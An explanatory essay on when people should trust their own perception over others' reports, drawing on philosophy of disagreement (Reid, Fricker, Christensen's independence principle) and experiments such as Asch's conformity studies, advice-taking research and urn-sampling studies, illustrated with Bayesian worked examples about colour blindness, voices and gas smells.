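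## How to judge whose experience to believe

Suppose a woman hears voices in the hall and her husband tells her nobody is there. To believe him, she has to hear what he says, remember that she has heard voices before when nobody was there, and judge that he really looked and isn't just trying to calm her down. Even when she defers to him about the hall, she still relies on her own hearing, memory and judgement of character.

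This hardly matters to the man frying the burger, because he hears his wife's verdict and his hearing is fine. It matters more to the voice hearer, because she also has to rely on her hearing for the bystander's denial. In the earlier example, one denial lowered her confidence that a voice was real from 83% to 33%, assuming she heard the denial correctly. Suppose instead that she hears 95% of real denials and mistakenly hears one 20% of the time when the bystander makes none. If the voice was real, the chance that she hears a denial, real or not, is (0.10 × 0.95) + (0.90 × 0.20), or 27.5%. If it wasn't, the chance is about 91%. The likelihood ratio of a denial is now 0.30 instead of 0.105, which leaves her 59% confident that the voice was real. If the bystander shakes his head or writes his answer down, her confidence can drop back to 33%.

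Michael Huemer argues in *Epistemological Egoism and Agent-Centered Norms* that each person's own experiences are her only basic source of evidence, and that she needs evidence that other people are reliable before she can rely on theirs. If a friend seems to see a squirrel, that alone gives her no reason to think there is one. She believes him because she has learned that people who seem to see squirrels are nearly always right. She can't require the same evidence before trusting her own experiences, because it would have to come from other experiences of her own, which she couldn't yet trust. Huemer still thinks most people defer too little, since they have plenty of evidence that others are reliable.

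### From trusting oneself to trusting others

Some philosophers think that other people deserve trust from the start. In *The Philosophy of Reid*, Reid asked a sceptic who trusted reason but not the senses why he trusted only one of them, when "they came both out of the same shop". Reid thought that belief in testimony was equally natural. If people learned to believe others through reasoning and experience, he argued, children would be the most suspicious people and the old and wise the most trusting, but children believe everything until somebody deceives them.

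Reid also noticed that experience weakens our trust in what people tell us, because they sometimes lie, but strengthens our trust in our senses, because the laws of nature don't change. A voice hearer may have learned the opposite, if her husband has never lied to her and she has heard voices every week that weren't there. Reid's view leaves room for this, since he wrote that even mature reason finds "a necessity of borrowing light from testimony, where she has none within herself".

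Richard Foley and Linda Zagzebski have tried to show that anyone who trusts herself must, to be consistent, trust others too. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, sets out the argument in order to reject it. The argument starts from the fact that nobody can prove her own faculties are reliable without using them. Descartes tried, but his argument was circular because he used his clear ideas to prove that God exists, then relied on God to guarantee those ideas. We trust our faculties anyway, because otherwise we could have no beliefs at all. Other people have much the same faculties, so if we presume without proof that ours are reliable, we have no good reason not to presume the same of theirs. Zagzebski (2013), in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, concludes that relying only on oneself is as indefensible in matters of belief as selfishness is in ethics.

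This argument isn't enough to justify Dalton in deferring to his friends about red and green. It assumes that other people's faculties are like one's own, but his friends saw those colors differently from him. His brother's eyes were the most like his, and his brother made the same mistakes. The argument also shows, at best, that he should trust others only as much as himself, while deferring means trusting them more.

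Fricker thinks that as we use our own faculties, we gradually build up a picture of the world, which includes the fact that many people are trustworthy about particular subjects. On her view, our reason to believe them comes from this picture and has little to do with consistency. She thinks people should give up a firm opinion for someone else's only when they have evidence that the other person is more expert on that subject. This fits Dalton's case well, because he had evidence about his friends' colour vision in particular and didn't need a general theory of human trustworthiness.

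On Fricker's reading of Foley, we may trust our faculties without proof because we can't avoid using them. That is true of memory and basic reasoning, but a colour-blind electrician doesn't have to use his eyes to tell a red wire from a green one. He can ask someone or use a tester. So this argument doesn't justify trusting a single sense on a single question when something better is available.

### The independence principle

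Suppose a doctor who has been awake for 27 hours works out a drug dose from a patient's chart, then remembers that tiredness impairs this kind of judgement. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, points out that the doctor can't reasonably dismiss the worry by thinking, "The chart supports this dose, and this is the dose I chose, so I can't be impaired." That would be a bad argument even if the doctor had read the chart correctly. Dalton would have made the same mistake if he had reasoned that his friends must be colour-blind because the tablecloth was brownish red and they called it green.

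Christensen and others have proposed the independence principle to block such reasoning. Under the version that Lord quotes and argues against in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, someone assessing another person's belief must not rely on the reasoning behind her own belief. When they disagree about what they perceive, she must set aside the disputed experience when judging which of them is more reliable about it.

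Thomas Kelly thinks this needs no special principle. Once an expert contradicts you, your total evidence no longer supports your belief, so you can't use that belief to dismiss her. Christensen replies with a pair of maths tests. In one, you know that the examiners assigned the right answers at random to five letters, so you are 20% confident in answer C, which is 15. Then you read the question, 2.5 × (9 − 3), and rightly become almost certain. In the other, you work out the same sum and then learn that you have taken a drug that makes people get such sums wrong four times out of five while feeling clear-headed. Now your confidence should drop to about 20%. In both tests you have a proof that the answer is 15 and a statistic that suggests 20%. If you only had to add up your evidence, it would be hard to see why the proof should outweigh the statistic only when you haven't taken the drug.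 The independence principle explains this, because the drug gives you a reason to doubt the thinking you would use to follow the proof.

The principle does let you use facts about your experience, as long as you don't assume the experience is accurate. One test is whether you could have made the same argument in advance. Before looking out at the quad, you could have said, "If I plainly see somebody and my friend says there's nobody there, he may be joking." So Lackey's reason for trusting yourself about the dean respects the principle. But you couldn't have argued in advance that your friend would be wrong because the dean is there.

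The man who sees a patch on the khaki jacket can use the same method. He can trust himself about this patch if the patches that only he can see have usually turned out to be real repairs, but not if half of them turned out to be nothing, however obvious this one looks. Christensen makes this point with exam questions that include decoys, wrong answers that look right. You spot what seems to be a decoy, and your friend chooses it. If people who seem to spot decoys are usually right, you can keep your answer. But you can't if the examiners have planted just as many right answers that look like decoys, and your friend has been right half the time in such disagreements. Your reasoning about the question is the same in both exams, so it can't be what justifies dismissing her answer.

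How much a person has to set aside is a harder question. If the voice hearer set aside everything she had ever perceived, she would have no way to judge her husband's reliability or anyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions of the principle, which Katia Vavova and Christensen both distinguish. The first requires people to revise their beliefs unless they have independent reason to trust themselves. Nobody could have such a reason for all their senses at once, so this version leads to scepticism. The second requires people to revise only when they have independent reason to think they are mistaken. The voice hearer's past false alarms give her such a reason about voices, but she has none about the furniture.

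### Looking again

The forager who counted 50 successes was checking her judgement against itself, which philosophers call bootstrapping. Without something like the independence principle, a person could check an unreliable sense the same way. Suppose a colour-blind man wants to know whether he can tell red socks from green ones. He writes down what colour each of ten socks looks, then checks his answers by looking again instead of reading the labels inside.

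| Sock | First look | Second look | His record | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | red | correct | red |
| 2 | green | green | correct | red |
| 3 | red | red | correct | green |
| 4 | green | green | correct | green |
| 5 | red | red | correct | red |
| 6 | red | red | correct | green |
| 7 | green | green | correct | red |
| 8 | green | green | correct | green |
| 9 | red | red | correct | green |
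| 10 | green | green | correct | green |

Suppose a man judges the colours of ten socks, then marks his answers by looking at the socks again. He gives himself ten out of ten, though he was right about only five. His eyes respond to each sock in the same way every time, so he would have scored ten whether his colour vision was perfect or useless. The score shows only that his perception is consistent, as it would be even if it reliably differed from other people's. The likelihood ratio of his perfect score is therefore 1, and he should be no more confident in his eyes than he was before.

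Looking again is a good way to catch slips, however. If a woman with ordinary vision misreads one label in ten at a glance, and her slips are unrelated, then two glances that agree are right 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%, of the time. Christensen argues similarly that rechecking a calculation is useful because the second attempt is evidence that the first went well, even if it adds no new mathematics. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, points out that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" in the independence principle could mean one episode of reasoning or every episode of that type. For the man with the socks, it has to mean every episode of that type, because a second look is a new episode with the same fault.

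### Agreement among other people

Trusting other people because they agree with one another is just as circular. If Dalton, his colour-blind brother and a sister with ordinary vision wanted to find out who sees colours best, they might score each person by how often they side with the majority. When the brothers agree that a pink geranium is blue, their sister loses a point, and after a hundred flowers she may have the worst score. The method guarantees that the majority will look reliable, just as the man with the socks was guaranteed to look reliable when he checked by looking again.

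Agreement is stronger evidence when people have had to pick one thing out of several. Reid thought testimony could be almost irresistible when the witnesses couldn't have colluded and were unlikely to tell the same story by chance. Suppose five cards look identical to a colour-blind man, and ten people who can't confer all point to the same one as the odd one out. If they were guessing, the other nine would all match the first about once in two million attempts (5⁹). They must be detecting some difference between the cards, though it might be a scratch rather than a colour.

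If ten people smell no gas, their agreement doesn't rule out a leak. Like the drinkers who tasted nothing odd in the wine, they may be unable to detect it, for example because they all have colds.

### Doubting the rules, and doubting the doubts

According to what philosophers call the *conciliatory* view, people should give way when others disagree with them. This view can undermine itself. In an example that Littlejohn quotes, Adam Elga compares the problem to a consumer magazine whose editors tell readers to buy only toaster X, but also to ignore the magazine and follow a rival that recommends only toaster Y, so nobody can follow all of their advice.

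Christensen's *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (2013) works through a numerical version. Connie is 99% sure that the conciliatory view is right. Steadman, whom she respects as an equal, is just as sure that people should be steadfast, so she drops to 50%. But at 50%, she thinks there is an even chance that she should have stayed at 99%, so she averages the two and goes up to about 75%. The conciliatory view now seems more likely again, so she comes back down to about 62%, and so on. The philosopher Matt Weiner showed that her confidence can settle at a stable value. If she began at 100%, her confidence *c* would have to satisfy *c* = 0.5*c* + (1 − *c*), which gives *c* = 2/3. Christensen still finds her reasoning odd, because the more likely she thinks the conciliatory view is, the more she lowers her confidence in it.

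Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, argues that it isn't arbitrary to exempt the principle from doubt. He compares it to a consumer magazine that always ranks itself first among consumer magazines. Its editors have to do this, since they can't consistently recommend a toaster while saying that a magazine with different recommendations is better. Neither Blessenohl, in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, nor Christensen is convinced. Christensen points out that philosophers make as many mistakes about disagreement as about anything else, so it would be strange to be certain on that subject alone.

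Christensen thinks people should follow the principle even while they doubt it, and he accepts that they will then hold some beliefs they suspect are irrational. He also argues that the same objection would count against rules that seem clearly right. If you think about a complicated question for ten minutes, and then learn that many cleverer people have studied it for years and independently reached the opposite conclusion, you should surely become less confident. Yet that rule could also undermine itself if enough clever people rejected it. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen admitted to being "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be".

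People whose perception reliably differs from others' can mostly avoid this problem. The electrician's rule is to believe people with ordinary colour vision about red and green. The rule covers only judgements about those colours, so it never applies to itself.

A related worry is that doubt may never stop. The blog post *Epistemic modesty* describes someone who reasons by a system R, realises that R might be faulty, and adopts a slightly less confident system, R′. But R′ might be faulty too, so she moves to R″, and so on until she believes almost nothing. Suppose she starts 90% confident that her kitchen is safe, and each time she reconsiders, she allows a 10% chance that her reasoning is worthless and she should be at 50%. Her confidence falls to 86%, then 82%, and after ten rounds it is 64%. But if each new doubt is a tenth as large as the one before (10%, then 1%, then 0.1%), her confidence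 never falls below about 85%.

The post considers but rejects limiting the doubts in this way, because meeting an equally good reasoner who disagrees should be able to lower your confidence to 50%. That seems to confuse two reasons for losing confidence. Meeting such a person gives you new evidence, which can change your confidence by any amount, while repeating "but I might be wrong" gives you none. A measured error rate also already includes mistakes of every kind, so someone who knows she is wrong about burning smells 60% of the time doesn't need to lower her confidence further to allow for errors in her nose, attention or reasoning.

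The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky advises people to spend most of their time on the question itself and less on how reliable they and others are. When they do consider reliability, he says they should accept their own conclusions about it unless they have specific evidence that someone else is better at judging it.

*Epistemic modesty* gives the case for being humbler. Suppose you are 80% confident of something, and someone just as intelligent, rational and well informed, who shares your basic assumptions, is 20% confident. Either of you could have missed something, and you have no evidence that it was the other person. If you don't have time to find out who did, you should both move to 50%. Yudkowsky complains that modest people often go further and judge themselves only as members of some very broad group. If a third of the people who don't think they are dreaming are asleep, that doesn't mean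 you should be only two-thirds sure that you are awake, because you know more about your situation than which group you belong to. Defenders of modesty reply that every crank also thinks he knows something special.

If a woman smells gas when nobody else does and has never tested her nose, the two sides would give her different advice. A defender of modesty might tell her to go by how often people in general are right when they smell something nobody else can, while Yudkowsky would let her use her own assessment. But if a gas detector had contradicted her nine times out of ten, both sides should tell her to take that record into account. The dispute matters most to people who haven't tested their perception, which is often easy to do.

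### Checks that break the circle

A useful check has a result that depends on what is there and that the person can learn without using the sense she doubts. If a voice hearer records a room on her phone, listening to the recording isn't enough, because she might hear the voice again. She can look at the sound level on the screen for the moment when she heard the voice. This requires trusting her eyes, but she has no particular reason to doubt them.

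One sense can check another. Reid thought that babies who handle the same toy over and over are seriously studying it, because touch teaches them to judge shape and distance by eye. He also observed that when familiar things look an unusual colour, the cause may be a disease in the person looking. If a woman's curtains, cat and milk all look slightly yellow overnight, she should first suspect a problem with her eyes.

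Sometimes you can check a perception later. A woman who thinks the milk is turning can write that down with the date and see whether it has curdled by Thursday. If she doesn't write it down beforehand, she may remember having been surer than she was.

A colour-blind man can test whether other people see a difference that he can't. He paints four cards from a tin labelled "red" and four from a tin labelled "green", writes the colour on the back of each, shuffles them and lays them face up. A friend who hasn't seen the backs sorts them into four reds and four greens, and the man checks the result by reading the backs. There are 70 ways to sort the cards, so a friend who was guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right. If a second friend sorts them in a different room, the chance that both would get a perfect score by guessing is 1 in 4,900. If both sort the cards correctly,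 the man has learned that they see something he doesn't.

Asking people what they perceive takes similar care. If the voice hearer asks "Did you hear that?" only after she hears a voice, her family will soon learn to say no without listening. She should also ask sometimes when she has heard nothing and sometimes when somebody really has spoken, and she should ask each person separately.

### A smell of gas

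Suppose a woman smells gas in her kitchen and the three other people in the house don't. Suppose also, using invented figures, that there is a leak on one evening in 1,000, and that she smells gas on 90% of evenings with a leak and 5% of evenings without one. Smelling gas then multiplies the odds of a leak by 18, from 1:999 to 18:999, which is a probability of about 1.8%.

The others have a weaker sense of smell. Each would miss a faint leak 60% of the time and smells nothing on 99% of evenings without a leak. If their errors are independent, each report of no smell multiplies the odds of a leak by 0.6/0.99, or about 0.61. After three such reports, the probability of a leak is 0.4%.

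She should therefore believe there is almost certainly no leak, but she should still get everyone out of the house. With the same stakes as in the earlier gas example, leaving is the better choice whenever the probability of a leak is above 1 in 1,000. If she had relied only on her family's reports, she would have estimated that probability at about 1 in 4,500 and stayed.

Now suppose the kitchen has a gas detector that sounds during 99% of leaks and on 1% of other evenings. If it sounds, the probability of a leak rises to 28%. If it is silent, the probability falls to about 1 in 25,000, and she can reasonably stay and finish her dinner. The silent detector is far better evidence than her three relatives, because it would probably have sounded if there had been a leak.

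The detector can also help her on later evenings. Each time she smells gas, she writes down whether it sounded, and on other evenings she notes that she smelled nothing. Suppose that after a year her notes show that she smells gas on half of all evenings when there isn't any. Then smelling gas multiplies the odds of a leak by only 1.8, and on an evening with three denials and no detector, the probability of a leak would be about 1 in 2,500. She could open a window and stay. If she had checked each smell by sniffing again instead, her notes would have been as worthless as the record of the ten socks.

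When a false alarm does more harm than a miss, the threshold for acting is much higher. Suppose the voice hearer thinks a colleague has just insulted her. If confronting an innocent person would be nine times as bad as letting a real insult pass, she should say something only when she is more than 90% sure. After a single denial from a bystander, she would be only 33% sure.

### When the judge is impaired too

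All these checks require someone who can carry them out and accept the results. A failing memory alone can spoil them. Suppose a woman smells burning 40 times in a year and is right 10 times. If she remembers all 10 burnt pans but only 10 of the 30 false alarms, she will think she is right half the time instead of a quarter. A written record would correct this if she remembered to keep it.

Doubting your memory can also change how you should treat other people's reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a teacher who has growing evidence that his memory is getting worse. He thinks a student is called Sarah, then hears somebody call her Kate. Before hearing this, he is 99% sure of "Sarah" if he ignores the evidence about his memory, and 90% sure if he takes it into account. Suppose he is 20 times as likely to hear "Kate" if her name isn't Sarah as if it is. He will then still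 be 83% sure of "Sarah" if he ignored the evidence, but only 31% sure if he took it into account. A teacher who has forgotten how often he gets names wrong will therefore be the hardest to correct, even though he may need it most.

Hypoxia is worse because its victims still feel clear-headed. If a pilot with hypoxia asks herself whether she is thinking straight, she will answer yes whether she is or not, so her answer is almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of about 1). A person with a delusion may be in a similar position if she takes every denial of it as a sign that the speaker is lying.

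The pilot can partly protect herself from hypoxia by resolving, before she takes off, to put on an oxygen mask whenever the altimeter passes a certain height, however good she feels. Then she has to trust only her reading of the altimeter and her willingness to keep to the plan, but hypoxia could impair both. She might misread the altimeter, or read it correctly and decide that the rule was meant for weaker pilots. A controller might notice over the radio that she is confused and tell her to descend, but she would have to use the same impaired judgement to decide whether to believe him, and she would feel sure that nothing was wrong with it.

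## What people do when their perception and other people's reports conflict

Experiments on how people respond to conflicting reports seem at first to contradict each other. In some experiments, people give up what they can plainly see because other people report something different, while in others they barely adjust their judgment towards that of someone who is at least as likely to be right as they are.

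### Asch's lines

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed groups of people a line and asked each person to say aloud which of three other lines was the same length. Only one person in each group was a real participant. The rest were confederates who worked for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn. Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956) describes the participant as a minority of one against a unanimous majority.

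Asch's line-judging task was easy. People who did it without group pressure were wrong less than 1% of the time, according to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 participants gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time when the group was wrong. It also cites a meta-analysis of 44 close replications, which found an average of 25%.

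These averages hide large differences between people. The British Psychological Society reports that about a quarter of participants never yielded to the group, while only about one in 20 yielded every time. Of 20 recent textbooks that the psychologist Richard Griggs checked, 16 mentioned that about 75% of participants yielded at least once, but none mentioned that 95% defied the group at least once. *Manufacturing Pessimism* makes a similar complaint, pointing out that about 68% of the answers on these trials were independent.

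Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in Bern in 2021 with 210 participants, most of them students, and five confederates in each group. The confederates gave wrong answers on six of the ten trials. Participants who received only a flat fee went along with them 33% of the time, though the rate varied from 10% on one trial to 47% on another. Participants who also earned one Swiss franc for every correct answer went along 25% of the time.

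### Seeing the wrong answer or only saying it

Someone who says "line 1" while still believing the answer is line 2 hasn't deferred to the group. Asch interviewed his participants afterwards and sorted those who had yielded into three categories. A few had apparently come to see the wrong line as the right one. Some had seen the lines correctly but decided that their eyes must be mistaken. Others knew that the group was wrong and went along with it. According to Asch's first report, in 1951, most of those who yielded had doubted their eyes, but according to some later summaries, most had knowingly gone along with a wrong answer.

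The payments in Bern give some indication of how many people gave the group's answer without believing it. People who sincerely believe the group have no reason to change their answer for a franc, so the fall from 33% to 25% suggests that about a quarter of the wrong answers came from people who knew better, or would have if they had looked harder. The true share could be larger, since some people would give up a franc to avoid standing out.

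Offering people money for accuracy can make them conform less or more, depending on how hard the task is. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment from 1996 in which 90 people had to identify figures they had seen, after two confederates had given wrong answers. A prize for accuracy roughly halved conformity, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. The samples were small, but a sensible person who cared about being right would behave this way, relying on their own eyes when they could see well and on other people when they couldn't.

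The participants in Bern also answered five political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power. On average, the share who said yes was 38 percentage points higher when the confederates had said yes than when they had said no. This suggests that other people's answers can sway people about as much on questions that don't involve perception as on judgments about lines.

### Was it unreasonable to yield?

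A participant in Asch's experiment who believed the others were answering honestly had a strong reason to accept their answer, although the story is usually told as a warning against giving way. Suppose line 2 looks like the match to her, but five strangers say it is line 1. Suppose also that everyone judges such lines correctly 99% of the time, and that their mistakes fall equally on the two wrong lines. If the five are honest and judged independently, either she has made a mistake that happens once in 200 trials, or all five have made a mistake that rare at the same time. The odds are more than a billion to one that she is wrong.

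However, she might suspect that the others are deliberately giving a wrong answer. The table shows how sure she should be of her own answer, depending on how likely she thought this was beforehand. The last column is for someone who knows that she judges lines correctly only 80% of the time.

| Chance of a trick | Confidence in her own answer if she is right 99% of the time | Confidence in her own answer if she is right 80% of the time |
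|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 51% | 4% |
| 10% | 92% | 32% |

With ordinary eyesight, a 1% suspicion should leave her undecided, and a 10% suspicion should make her stand firm. If she thinks the other four merely copied the first, it is one person's word against hers, and she should be 50% sure that she is right. In Bern, only three people said afterwards that they had recognised the experiment or suspected the others, though another 24 guessed it was about group pressure. By this reckoning, some of the people who trusted their eyes should have deferred more, and were right only because the experimenters had rigged the reports.

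Someone who knows her perception is unreliable should defer to other people's reports even if she is fairly suspicious of them. Asch's participants had no such knowledge, so his experiment doesn't show how a colour-blind person would respond to five people who told him his tie was green.

A Japanese experiment from 2010 came closer to a real difference in perception. Participants wore polarised sunglasses that let the experimenters show different people different lines on the same screen, so they could disagree without anyone lying. The 16 women conformed at about the rate Asch found, while the 10 men didn't conform at all. The groups are too small to say much about differences between men and women, but the women's answers show that people sometimes yield to honest reports as well as to staged ones.

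### How far people move towards advice

In studies of advice-taking, people usually respond to one other person instead of a unanimous group, and they answer in private. A participant makes an estimate, learns what somebody else estimated, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists measure the weight she gave to the advice as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

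Suppose someone guesses that Marilyn Monroe died in 1970 and then learns that another person said 1960. If they change their answer to 1967, they have moved three of the ten years toward the other person's answer, giving the advice a weight of 30%. Ignoring the advice would give it a weight of 0%, and adopting it completely would give it a weight of 100%.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 37% of the way towards an adviser's estimate when they had no indication of how good the advice was. They moved 32% of the way if the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, and 48% if it suggested good advice. Psychologists call this tendency to give one's own estimate too much weight *egocentric discounting*. These averages can be misleading because people often keep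 their own answer or switch to the adviser's instead of settling somewhere in between.

How much this reduces accuracy depends on the adviser. Suppose that neither person tends to guess too high or too low and that their errors are unrelated. If the participant gives the advice a weight of *w*, and the adviser's usual error is *k* times hers, using the advice multiplies her average squared error by (1 − *w*)² + *k*²*w*².

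| Weight of advice | Error if the adviser is as accurate as she is (*k* = 1) | Error if the adviser's usual error is half hers (*k* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 37% | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 48% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.25 |

When an adviser is as accurate as the person being advised, the best weight to give the adviser's answer is 50%, but 37% is nearly as good. When the adviser is twice as accurate, the best weight is 80%, and giving it only 48% leaves the person with a larger error than adopting the adviser's answer outright. Egocentric discounting, the tendency to give other people's answers too little weight, therefore does little harm when the adviser is equally accurate, but much more when the person's own impression is poor, as a colour-deficient man's often is when he is choosing tomatoes.

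One suggested reason people discount advice, according to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, is that they start from their own estimate and don't adjust it far enough. Another is that they know their own reasons but can't see the adviser's. This could excuse some discounting, since a person with good reasons may suspect that the adviser had none. But *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* found that people still trusted their own judgment too much when they received feedback after every trial, and even after being told how good they and the adviser were. They still adjusted to how good the adviser was, and on average they missed only 13% of the improvement in accuracy that the advice made possible.

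Many of these studies used general knowledge questions or forecasts, so they show how people treat others' opinions more than reports of what others perceive. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* also points out that most of the "advice" was just someone else's answer, not an attempt to help. You might reasonably give more weight to a friend's warning that your milk is off than to a stranger's guess on a list.

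### Balls from the same urn

In most advice studies, participants can justify discounting advice by saying that they know more about their own evidence than about the adviser's. Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) ruled out this justification in *Not Learning from Others*. Their participants guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red after drawing one, five or nine balls and putting each one back. A draw was equally good evidence whoever made it, so participants had no reason to give a partner's draws less weight.

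The first experiment had 500 participants in Chennai, India. In some rounds, a participant drew two sets of red and white balls alone. In others, the participant drew one set and a partner drew the other, and the two could talk before each privately guessed what share of the balls were red. They split the earnings from one randomly chosen guess, so they had good reason to share what they knew. Yet their guesses responded 54% less to their partner's draws than to their own. Suppose a woman draws four red balls and one white, and her partner draws one red and four white. Together they have five of each, so she should guess that half the balls are red. With a 54% discount, she would count her partner's surplus of three white balls as only about 1.4 and guess that most of the balls are red.

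To check whether the partners were just bad at explaining what they had drawn, Conlon and colleagues had the experimenter tell participants exactly what their partner drew. The discount rose to 87%. When the partners could also talk afterwards, it was 46%. In a second experiment, with 292 adults, people sat beside their partner and watched the balls come out of the urn, but still gave their partner's draws 41% less weight than their own. Distrust can't easily explain that, because they had seen the draws themselves.

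The discount was much smaller, 17%, in an online experiment with 4,489 people in Britain and the United States. Afterwards, 77% of them said they had treated both sets of draws alike, but even these people gave their partner's draws 15% less weight. Forgetting seems to explain part of the effect, since people who remembered both sets perfectly discounted their partner's by only 9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

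Participants seem to have given more weight to information they had done something to get. When they clicked a button to make their own draws, they discounted their partner's by 17 to 19%. When both sets simply appeared on the screen, labelled "Your" and "Partner's", the discount was only 4%, too small to distinguish from zero. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people might learn more from others if they actively tried to find out what others know. Dalton did this when he sent out his ribbons and questions. Similarly, someone who goes round the house asking what each person can smell may take the answers more seriously than if the others had just called out to her.

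The relationship between the two people can also matter. In *Learning in the Household* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2021), married women treated their husband's information the same as their own, while men responded less than half as much to information their wife had discovered as to their own. When the partners were strangers, both men and women heavily discounted the other person's information. A man frying burgers might similarly give too little weight to his wife's report that the meat is still pink.

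These experiments are strong evidence that people sometimes defer too little, because the right weight is known exactly. They are weaker evidence about perception that reliably differs, because participants had no reason to think their own draws were worse than their partner's, and the size of the discount varied widely between experiments.

### Pairs of unequal skill

When one person is better at a task than another, people often give the difference too little weight. Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) describes an experiment by Mahmoodi and colleagues with 98 men in Denmark, Iran and China. The men worked in pairs and had to say which of two brief displays contained a faint target. Each man gave his answer and said how sure he was. If they disagreed, the computer picked one of them at random to make the joint decision. Each pair did this 256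 times.

In these disagreements, the better man's first answer was right about 70% of the time, but he still sided with his partner more than 40% of the time. When the weaker man had to decide, he sided with the better one only about half the time. Each man treated the other almost as an equal, which is the equality bias again.

Medical Xpress says that the better man should have sided with his partner 30% of the time. That is right only if he could tell exactly which disagreements his partner was right about. If he couldn't tell at all, he should have always stuck to his own answer, which would have made him right 70% of the time. Siding with his partner in a random 30% of disagreements would have made him right only 58% of the time, and siding with him in a random 40% only 54%. The partners' confidence gave him some clue to who was right, so the best rate was probably between 0 and 30%.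 More than 40% is too high on any of these assumptions.

The bias persisted when the researchers showed the men how well each was doing, offered money for correct decisions, or secretly made the task harder for the weaker man. They found no significant difference between the three countries, but 98 men are too few to support Medical Xpress's statement that the bias is a "universal human trait".

Bahrami, the senior researcher, suggests that people may want to share the blame for mistakes or avoid shutting someone out. *Making better decisions in groups* adds that treating everyone equally may prevent arguments, and that people in small groups come to express similar levels of confidence, which makes differences in ability harder to notice. These motives are sensible for a joint decision but are poor reasons for a belief, and the men may have privately believed something different from what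 they chose. Another study, *Who Gains More*, found that pairs of unequal skill simply averaged their estimates of where numbers belonged on a line.

In experiments on both egocentric discounting and the equality bias, people gave the other person's opinion about half the weight or somewhat less, almost regardless of who was better. That is nearly right for two equals, but it leads a sharp observer to listen too much, as the better man did in the equality bias experiments, so that bias can look like the opposite of egocentric discounting. It also leads a poor observer to listen too little, so a person whose perception is worse than other people's should expect her natural inclination to leave her too close to her own view.

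### People who know that they perceive differently

All these participants had ordinary perception, as far as anyone knew. There is much less research on what people do when they already know that their perception differs from other people's. The existing research suggests that they often avoid choosing between their own experience and another person's word by finding other information to rely on.

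Many colour-deficient drivers learn the position of each traffic light, so they don't need to identify its colour. Almustanyir reports that they don't have significantly more accidents than other drivers, although some confuse traffic lights with street lamps, and those with the protan form can be slow to notice red lights. A driver who uses position relied on other people once, to learn that the top light is red, and has used his own eyes since. He neither trusts his own experience of the colour nor defers to a passenger about it. This method works only where people have arranged things in a fixed order, so it can't help him judge whether a tomato is ripe.

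*Design considerations for the ideal low vision aid* (Golubova, Starke and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 32 people in Britain with impaired sight. They had spent a week recording every situation in which they would have liked a perfect visual aid. All of them already used at least one aid, such as a magnifier, and 72% named other ways of coping as well. Reading was the task they most often called important, and some mentioned identifying medicines, finding things on crowded shelves or matching clothes. For many of these tasks, another person could tell them what they needed to know.

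A man of 63 described going to a shop for a washbag and asking an assistant for help twice. He had no doubt that she could see the shelves better than he could, and would presumably have believed whatever she told him, but he didn't want to ask her again, so he went home without the washbag. The same worry about other people's attention came up when participants discussed the recording glasses they had worn. Half had felt self-conscious in them, and two-thirds wanted an aid that nobody would notice.

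This suggests that people may use too few reports even when they fully trust them. This is weak evidence, because Golubova and colleagues set out to design better aids, recruited people through a clinic and a network of volunteers, and didn't measure how often anyone believed or rejected what others told them. They also interviewed people who knew about their impairment, whereas someone who doesn't know she is colour-blind has no particular reason to ask others about colours.

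### Advice and psychosis

Psychosis is a state in which people partly lose touch with reality, often by hearing voices or holding delusions. A delusion is, roughly, a belief that someone keeps despite obvious evidence against it and that their culture or religion doesn't explain. Schizophrenia is the best-known condition that involves psychosis. Because people with delusions so often reject what others tell them, they may seem to give too little weight to other people's word in general.

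Kaliuzhna, Chambon and colleagues tested this idea in *Belief Revision and Delusions* (2012). They asked 30 patients with schizophrenia and a comparison group of 30 people for the dates of 35 events, such as Napoleon's coronation. Each participant then saw another person's answer to each question and could revise their own. The patients showed less egocentric discounting than the comparison group. Their average error fell from 30.4 years to 16.4, while the comparison group's fell from 28.2 to 15.8. The patients were also no more confident in their initial answers than the comparison group.

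Both groups would have done even better by copying the advice, which was wrong by only 12.3 years on average. But they couldn't have known this, because Kaliuzhna and colleagues told them only that the advice came from people of similar age and education. Given only that, moving their answers halfway toward the advice would have been sensible, so the patients' greater willingness to change their answers probably helped them.

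The result doesn't show that the patients would have listened to anyone about their delusions. None of the questions concerned the delusions, and all the patients were stable and on medication. A person may accept correction on other subjects and still be unable to accept it about a delusion. Kaliuzhna and colleagues mention an earlier study in which researchers asked 100 patients with delusions for any other possible explanation of their experiences, and 76 couldn't think of one.

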